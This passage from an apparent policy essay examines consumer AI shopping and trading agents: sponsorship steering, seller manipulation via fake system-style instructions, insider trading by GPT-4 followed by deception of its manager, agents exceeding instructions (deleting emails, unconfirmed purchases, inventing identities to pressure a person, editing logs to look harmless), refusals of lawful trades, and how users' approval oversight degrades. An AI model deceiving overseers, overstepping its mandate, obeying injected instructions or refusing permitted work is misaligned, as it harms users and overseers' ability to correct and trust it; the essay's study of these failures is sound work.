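Agents can also favour products for reasons unrelated to sponsorship. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock shopping site and asked models to choose one of eight products, such as staplers or toothpaste. They randomly changed the products' positions, prices, ratings and labels to estimate the effect of each. They told the models only to choose something suitable for a typical person.

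The researchers modelled the probability that an agent would choose product *j* as

P(*j*) = exp(*U*ⱼ) / Σ exp(*U*ₖ),

where *U* is a score for how attractive a product is to the agent and the sum covers all eight products. A higher price lowers the score, and a good rating raises it. The estimates also show how much more a seller could charge for a product with a favourable label without making it less attractive:

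possible price increase = exp(effect of label / effect of price) − 1.

For GPT-4.1, an "Overall Pick" label offset a price increase of about 65%, based on effects of 0.802 for the label and −1.612 for price. The agent was about as likely to choose a stapler with the label at $33 as the same stapler without it at $20. The label offset a price increase of 92% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 138% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

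A product's position on the page also affected the agents' choices. For Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, moving a product from the bottom row to the top made up for roughly a doubling of its price. Telling the agents to ignore position did not help much. These preferences can change without warning. An update to Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, switched its preference from the bottom row to the top.

None of this is disloyal in itself, but whoever controls the page can profit from it by selling the best positions, and Amazon controls both the page and the agent. If a company discovered that its agent overpaid for products in certain positions and then sold those positions to advertisers, an accidental bias would become a conflict of interest.

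The agents were slightly less likely to choose a product labeled "Sponsored". With GPT-4.1, for example, the label reduced a 10% chance of being chosen to 8.0%. Sponsorship in the system prompt had the opposite effect on at least one of the same models. In the flight experiments, Claude Sonnet 4 brought up the sponsored alternative at least 94% of the time after the user had asked for another airline. The agent's deployer may therefore be a greater threat to the user than an advertiser on a shop's page.

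Microsoft researchers and colleagues studied a whole market of agents. In Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, agents for simulated customers searched for restaurants or contractors, exchanged messages with the businesses' agents and paid for an order. The benefit to a customer was

*U* = *V* × *F* − *P*,

where *V* is what the order was worth to the customer, *P* is the price, and *F* is 1 if the order met every requirement and 0 if it did not. If dinner was worth $40 and cost $18, the customer gained $22. If the restaurant lacked the parking the customer had asked for, the customer lost the $18.

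GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total benefit for customers when given the three best matches. Increasing the number of search results from three to 100 reduced customers' total benefit by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

Agents also accepted the first offer they received 60–100% of the time, depending on the model and the type of business. A restaurant could therefore gain more by replying quickly than by cutting its prices. Bansal and colleagues attribute customers' losses to agents' mistakes, not to conflicting incentives, so a duty of loyalty would not address those losses.

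### What sellers can do to an agent

Some businesses in the simulated market tried to manipulate the customers' agents with false awards, invented reviews, warnings of food poisoning at rival restaurants or text that imitated a system instruction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost completely. GPT-4o and two smaller open-weight models were much more vulnerable, and the fake instructions often diverted all their payments to the dishonest business.

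Sellers can also influence agents without lying. Allouah and colleagues had a second model rewrite one product's description to appeal to the shopping agent, without inventing features. The product's share of purchases rose by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on the agent. Only a quarter of the rewrites had a statistically significant effect, but one raised an iPhone case's share by 23.6 points.

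Shops have always written descriptions to attract customers, so it would be odd to ban this when an agent does the shopping. Lies and hidden instructions are different because they deceive the agent, and the user never gets a chance to judge them. The deployer did not cause this deception, but it can test its agent against known tricks before letting it spend money.

### Bargaining with a weaker model

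A user may also lose out because the other side has a better agent. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested this with 69 of the company's employees, who each received $100 to spend. Claude asked them what they wanted to buy and sell, and their agents then bargained without consulting them. In the version of the market where people exchanged the goods, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. One agent bought a snowboard identical to one its user already owned.

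In two of the three other versions Anthropic ran for research, each employee had an even chance of having Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, sellers with Opus got $2.68 more on average than sellers with Haiku, and buyers with Opus paid $2.45 less. These differences were 12–13% of the average price, which was about $20. Opus sold one broken bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold the same bicycle for $38.

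The employees did not notice the difference. They rated the fairness of deals by Opus 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku 4.06, on a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices, so users could not make up for a weaker model with tougher instructions. The participants were volunteers trading cheap belongings with colleagues, and a market full of professional sellers could be harsher.

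An agent's bargaining skill matters less for trading shares, because an agent buying a popular share accepts the market price. It could matter a great deal for second-hand cars or building work. A deployer saves money by running a cheaper model, so it may have a reason to give customers a weaker agent without telling them. Disclosing the model would help a little, but disclosing the result of a bargaining test would be more useful.

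### When the law conflicts with the user's wishes

Loyalty to the user has legal limits. In 2023, Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had GPT-4 act as a trader at a simulated firm that was struggling and needed better results (*Large Language Models Can Strategically Deceive Their Users When Put Under Pressure*). GPT-4 received a tip about an unannounced merger and knew that management disapproved of insider trading. It usually bought the shares anyway, then hid the real reason from its manager, although nobody had told it to deceive anyone.

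GPT-4 sought profit for the firm in a way the firm had forbidden, and then misled the firm. A duty to follow instructions and report truthfully would help with this kind of failure. A ban on commissions would not, because GPT-4 was not serving a rival or an advertiser.

Agents newer than GPT-4 still sometimes exceed their authority, though the recent evidence comes from outside trading. Genasci Smith and colleagues cite an August 2026 report by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which agents took unauthorised actions in 19 of 122 test cases. Some of these actions were attempts to deceive real people. Repeating the 2023 experiment would tell us less today, because newer models may have read about it in training and recognise it.

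The user of a consumer agent may be the one who wants to break the law. Someone who hears about a merger at work could tell an agent to buy the shares before the announcement. Riedl and Desai point out that a user's authority never overrides the law, and expect that training will often lead models to refuse malicious requests. But if the user does not mention the merger, the instruction looks like any other order. The broker's market surveillance would be more likely than the agent to catch the trade.

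The opposite complaint, that models resist trades their users ask for, came up on Robinhood's July 2026 earnings call. If the trade is lawful and the user understands the risk, a refusal puts the developer's judgement ahead of the user's. The refusal does little harm if the user can place the order by hand. It could do much more if the agent is supposed to sell overnight and refuses while the user is asleep.

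A model's willingness to refuse can also protect users. With extended thinking switched off, Claude 4.5 Opus became much less likely to recommend the sponsored flight, even when it was instructed to serve only the booking company. Developers could try to keep models willing to refuse such instructions from deployers while making them more willing to carry out a user's lawful orders.

### Where a loyalty rule would help, and how to test for disloyalty

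The sponsorship experiments are the strongest evidence for a loyalty rule. A deployer can steer many models towards a much worse deal with a few sentences. Users cannot see those sentences, and labels may not help much. The ban on harmful steering that Genasci Smith and colleagues propose would address this directly and place little burden on honest companies.

Companies should test their agents for accidental biases and weak bargaining, and publish the results. Allouah and colleagues propose public dashboards that show how each shopping agent responds to price, position, ratings and labels. Companies would have to update them with every new version of a model. Regulators could require similar figures from brokers, including how often their agents trade, how much they spend on options and what the broker earns from those orders.

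Payment for order flow falls between these cases. Schwab's robo-adviser showed that a regulated firm can act on a conflict of interest, but nobody has shown that Robinhood's agents do. Auditors could test this by comparing the in-app agent with a neutral version of the same model that lacks Robinhood's prompts and paid data. Both would get identical accounts, market data and instructions. If the in-app agent bought options for cautious customers more often, the auditors could add Robinhood's prompts and data to the neutral version one at a time to find the cause. They would also need to compare models from different developers, since both versions would share any bias from training.

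The number of trials depends on how small an effect the auditors want to detect. For a choice that an agent makes about half the time, each version needs roughly

*n* = 4 / *d*²

trials to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* by the usual statistical standard. A difference of 20 percentage points requires about 100 trials of each version, and a difference of 5 points requires about 1,600. That is affordable for software, and a bias of 5 points could be worth a lot of money to a broker with 200,000 customers using agents.

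Auditors would have to test the finished product and examine the deployer's contracts for payments from sellers, because reading the system prompt would not be enough. *AdSteer* (2026) describes a way to insert advertising by changing the probabilities of a model's next words as it writes, so the prompt could look neutral.

They would also have to check their own methods. When Maier and colleagues first repeated the flight experiment, they found a sponsored recommendation rate of 4.7%, compared with about 65% implied by the original results. The model judging the answers had run out of space before giving a verdict, and the software had recorded every answer as unclear. A company whose audit had the same fault could have wrongly reported that its agent put users' interests first.

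## Whether users can supervise an agent

An audit can find a bias across thousands of trials, but often only the user looks at a particular order. The brokers' terms make the customer responsible for an agent's trades, which is fair only if the customer can understand what the agent proposes, notice when something goes wrong and stop it in time.

### What each form of oversight can prevent

Users can check orders beforehand, check some of them, read about them afterwards or cut the agent off.

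| Form of oversight | What it can prevent | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Approving every order | Any trade the user recognises as wrong | Trades the user misunderstands or approves out of habit |
| Approving orders above a threshold | Large mistakes | Many small mistakes that add up |
| Notice afterwards | A repeat of the mistake | The trade that has already gone through |
| Disconnecting the agent | All its later orders | Completed trades, and further losses on what the account holds |

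In the $10,000 example, the agent bought four options for $1,000 each. A rule requiring approval only for purchases above $2,000 would have allowed all four. A user notified of the first purchase could have stopped the other three and saved $3,000 if the purchases were a week apart, but not if the agent made them all in one morning while the user was at work.

Disconnecting the agent would not have reversed any purchase. The user would still have owned the options and had to decide whether to sell them at the current price. Disconnecting can even add risk if the agent was watching for the right moment to sell, because nobody is doing so afterward.

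*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a compromise for medium-risk actions, in which the software tells the user what it is about to do and allows perhaps 30 seconds to cancel. A broker could hold orders for that long, but the price might move in the meantime, and the delay helps only users who are looking at their phones.

### Approval habits among programmers

The best data on how people use these controls come from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports measurements that Anthropic published in February 2026. New users let the agent work without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people who had used it for around 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5%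 for new users.

Anthropic interprets this as users moving from checking each step to stepping in when something looks wrong. It also cautions, in a passage reposted by The Greek Courier (2026), that some of the change may come from people adjusting the product to their preferences, since Claude Code asked for approval by default.

Stepping in late works better in programming than in trading, because a programmer can usually restore an earlier version of a file. The data also include little financial activity, which made up no more than a few per cent of what agents did on Anthropic's platform.

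Users who have an agent ask for approval may not read its requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests. Most requests were probably safe, so this rate alone doesn't show whether users were reading them. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated checker blocked 89% of the same commands.

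Suppose an investor noticed bad orders as rarely as these testers did and judged each order independently. The chance of approving all four options trades would be

(1 − 0.136)⁴ ≈ 56%,

or 81% at the lower rate. The true figure could be higher still, since someone who sees nothing wrong with the first order will probably approve the others too.

But the testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. Anthropic was also arguing for its automated checker. A person with $10,000 at stake might check more carefully, but might also know much less about options trading than a professional tester knows about computer commands.

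*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents in real projects, covering 11,429 reviews over seven months. Approvals rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of each person's reviews to 42.4% in the last, while comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects did not rise. The agents may have improved during those months, which would justify some of the extra trust, but the study did not directly measure the code's quality.

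### An experiment with people outside the software industry

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested 113 people who did not work in software, a group more like Robinhood's customers. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested.

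Yan compared three designs. One group of participants approved or refused every action. For a second group, a model allowed eight routine actions and referred the other ten, including all seven unrequested ones, to the participant. A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

| Design | Requests per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
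|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 60% |
| Model refers some actions to the user | 10.0 | 54% |
| User's own standing rules | 10.9 | 40% |

Of the 34 people asked about every action, 11 approved a $25 airport lounge pass that nobody had requested, and 12 approved $12 of travel insurance. Most people refused these purchases, a much better result than in Anthropic's test, perhaps because there were only 18 requests and they were in plain language. Some people may have approved the lounge pass because they wanted it, so an approval was not necessarily a mistake.

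The standing rules did worst, mainly because participants avoided firm ones. They set 31 of the 35 spending rules to "ask". When the assistant asked about an action they hadn't requested, whether or not it involved spending, they approved it two-thirds of the time. People in all three groups reported feeling in control, so a customer's confidence is weak evidence of good supervision.

The experiment lasted about 11 minutes, so it cannot show how people behave after six months of requests, when habit would matter most. It also involved no real money, and Yan recruited some of the rule-writing group later, without random assignment.

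### Understanding the trade and the warnings

Even an attentive user can't supervise an agent well without being able to judge its proposals. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. Users made about 70% of the decisions on what to do but only 20% of those on how to do it. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up 19% of the time, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. Most of the benefit of expertise came from moving beyond the novice level, which suggests that a basic grasp of options might help an investor a good deal. But a model rated each user's expertise from the conversation, and a session that went badly may have made the user look less expert.

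Investors also get worse feedback than programmers, who can learn from a failed test that their code is broken. A losing trade may still have been a reasonable decision.

Help from a machine can make people less watchful. According to the essay *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026), Skitka and colleagues tested this with a flight simulator in 1999. People with an automated aid missed 41% of the problems it failed to flag, while people without one missed 3%. An investor who waits for an alert may similarly overlook a loss that triggers none. Flying a simulator is very different from managing savings, so the size of the effect may not carry over.

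Poorly written approval requests make supervision harder. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Problems with the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched to automatic approval, and in 31 the request did not explain what the command would do. A request to "buy 10 XYZ 50 calls" also fails to explain what the order could do. A more useful request for a beginner would read, "You could lose all $1,000 by 18 December, and you asked never to lose more than 10%."

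Risk disclosures depend on the same knowledge. Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that disclosure works only for people with the time, attention and skill to assess it. In a 2012 financial literacy study ordered by Congress, the SEC concluded that many American investors lacked basic financial knowledge. Brokers do not appear to have published how many customers read or understand the warnings about agents. Before customers turn approvals off, brokers could check their understanding by asking how much they would lose if an option expired worthless.

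### Agents that exceeded their instructions

Even an attentive user who gives a clear instruction can lose control of an agent. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails to delete and to wait for approval. It deleted hundreds, according to the OECD incident monitor's entry *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026). Yue said the inbox was so large that the agent had to compress its record of the conversation and lost the instruction to wait (reproduced in Willison, 2026). Yue sent several messages from a phone telling the agent to stop, then had to run to the computer.

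The incident involved no money, and one case is not enough to estimate how often this happens. But the cause could affect any agent that works for a long time, including one told to show the user each order before placing it. A broker's approval setting and a disconnect button that blocks orders at the broker are both safer than an instruction in the chat because they operate outside the model.

A smaller case did involve money. In February 2025, a user asked OpenAI's Operator agent to compare grocery prices, and it bought the $31.43 eggs mentioned earlier. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028* records that OpenAI's safeguard was supposed to require confirmation before any purchase, and OpenAI acknowledged the failure. The case shows that a confirmation step can fail, but not how often this happens in current products.

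The most serious recent evidence comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which was testing whether agents could solve a cybersecurity challenge. AISI's *Incident Report*, from August 2026, records 19 unauthorised actions across 10 of the 122 runs, not 19 runs as Genasci Smith and colleagues state. In the worst case, an agent invented identities to pressure a real person into accepting malicious code, but the person refused.

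AISI had deliberately opened internet access and disabled some safeguards, and had not told the agents to avoid such behaviour. One model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, took 17 of the 19 actions, mostly in a single connected effort. None of the tests involved managing anyone's money, so the 10 in 122 does not estimate how often a trading agent will break its mandate. The tests do show that a capable agent may go well beyond its task to reach a difficult goal, and an instruction like "grow this steadily, never lose more than 10%" can be difficult to meet.

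### Proving what the user authorised

After a loss, the user has to prove what the agent was allowed to do as well as what it did. *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of someone who asks an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys one. The retailer has a record of the order, the agent's provider has a record of the instruction, and the payment service has a record of the charge. All three records are accurate, but nothing links the charge to the instruction.

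The records of a trade are similarly scattered.

| What the user needs to prove | Record | Who is likely to hold it |
|---|---|---|
| What the user authorised | Instructions, limits and later changes, with dates | The deployer, and the broker for account settings |
| Why the agent acted | Model version, system prompt, data and tool requests | The deployer, and sometimes the developer |
| What checks took place | Warnings, approvals and blocked orders | The broker |
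| What the agent bought | Order, time and price | The broker |

For an in-app agent, the broker should have nearly all of this. With an outside assistant, the conversation is on another company's servers. Robinhood has promised to review what customers asked for, but it would then depend on the assistant to pass on their words. A user who deletes the chat may destroy the best evidence of what they asked for.

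Luitel proposes giving each task a reference number that appears in every company's records. The number would link those records to limits the user had approved, much like the limits in signed payment mandates. Warner's AI AGENT Act would not expressly require companies to link their records. The US standards agency, NIST, is working on how agents prove their authority, but its draft plan starts with agents inside organisations and leaves consumer agents for later.

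The record should not depend on the agent's own account. In the AISI tests, one agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The broker's log of tool requests is more reliable than an explanation the model writes afterwards. Each company should store its records where the agent cannot change them.

Good records would help the user claim compensation, but would probably not get the trade reversed. Sophie Gerber, who runs a regulatory reporting company, told Adoni that an agent's trades are very unlikely to be treated as invalid.

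### Asking only about large or irreversible actions

If people stop reading after dozens of approval requests, sending fewer might improve their decisions. The Stanford brief's consent requirement for high-stakes actions could reduce the number of requests in this way. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of programmers, similarly suggests letting low-risk actions proceed, asking for approval of risky ones and banning some others.

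The evidence that users can supervise an agent is encouraging but indirect. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it presented, compared with 3% of individual approval requests. Plans contain more to disagree with, so the gap does not prove that people read them more carefully. In Yan's experiment, referring only some actions to the user cut approval requests by 44%, and participants still blocked almost as many actions they had not asked for, but they did not judge the remaining requests any better.

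A trading agent could first show the user how it had translated the mandate into limits, such as "no more than $1,000 in total on options". It would then need the user's consent to buy a new type of investment, borrow money, send money out of the account or exceed a limit. Limits should apply to running totals, not single orders. Selling a widely traded share soon after buying it usually costs little, so the agent could trade small amounts of such shares without asking. A cryptocurrency transfer to a stranger is much harder to reverse, so the agent should ask first even if the amount is small.

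The user also needs more choices than yes or no. Software practitioners interviewed or surveyed about agent permissions often find those two choices too limited, and *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) recommends distinguishing between refusing one action and banning the whole approach. An investor who refuses one option, for example, may want to refuse them all. Attackers could also exploit approval requests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a Google DeepMind warning about attacks designed to wear reviewers down, so a sudden burst of requests should pause the agent.

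### A field trial

A broker could test targeted consent by randomly assigning willing customers to three versions of its in-app agent. The first would ask customers about every order, the second would ask only about the mandate and risky actions, and the third would notify them afterwards. All three would use the same model, permitted investments and loss cap.

The trial should last at least six months so that habits have time to form. Researchers would measure broken mandates, excess losses, approval requests, time spent, and trades missed while waiting for an answer. They should compare customers by assigned version, even if some later changed their settings, because people who turn approvals off may differ from those who keep them on.

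The broker could also occasionally propose an order that clearly broke the customer's own limit, and block it even if the customer approved it. Customers would have agreed to such tests at the start. The trial would need about 240 people in each group that received these requests to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 14% to 24% in the share who refused. Broken mandates may be rarer, and detecting a fall from 2% of customers to 1% would take about 2,300 people in each group, a small fraction of the customers who use Robinhood's agents.

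Before starting, the researchers should decide how many more broken mandates they would accept in return for fewer interruptions. If the second group stayed within that margin while answering far fewer requests, targeted consent would keep most of the benefit of delegation. Brokers could hardly treat each approval as an informed decision if customers who approved every order did no better than those who heard about trades afterwards.
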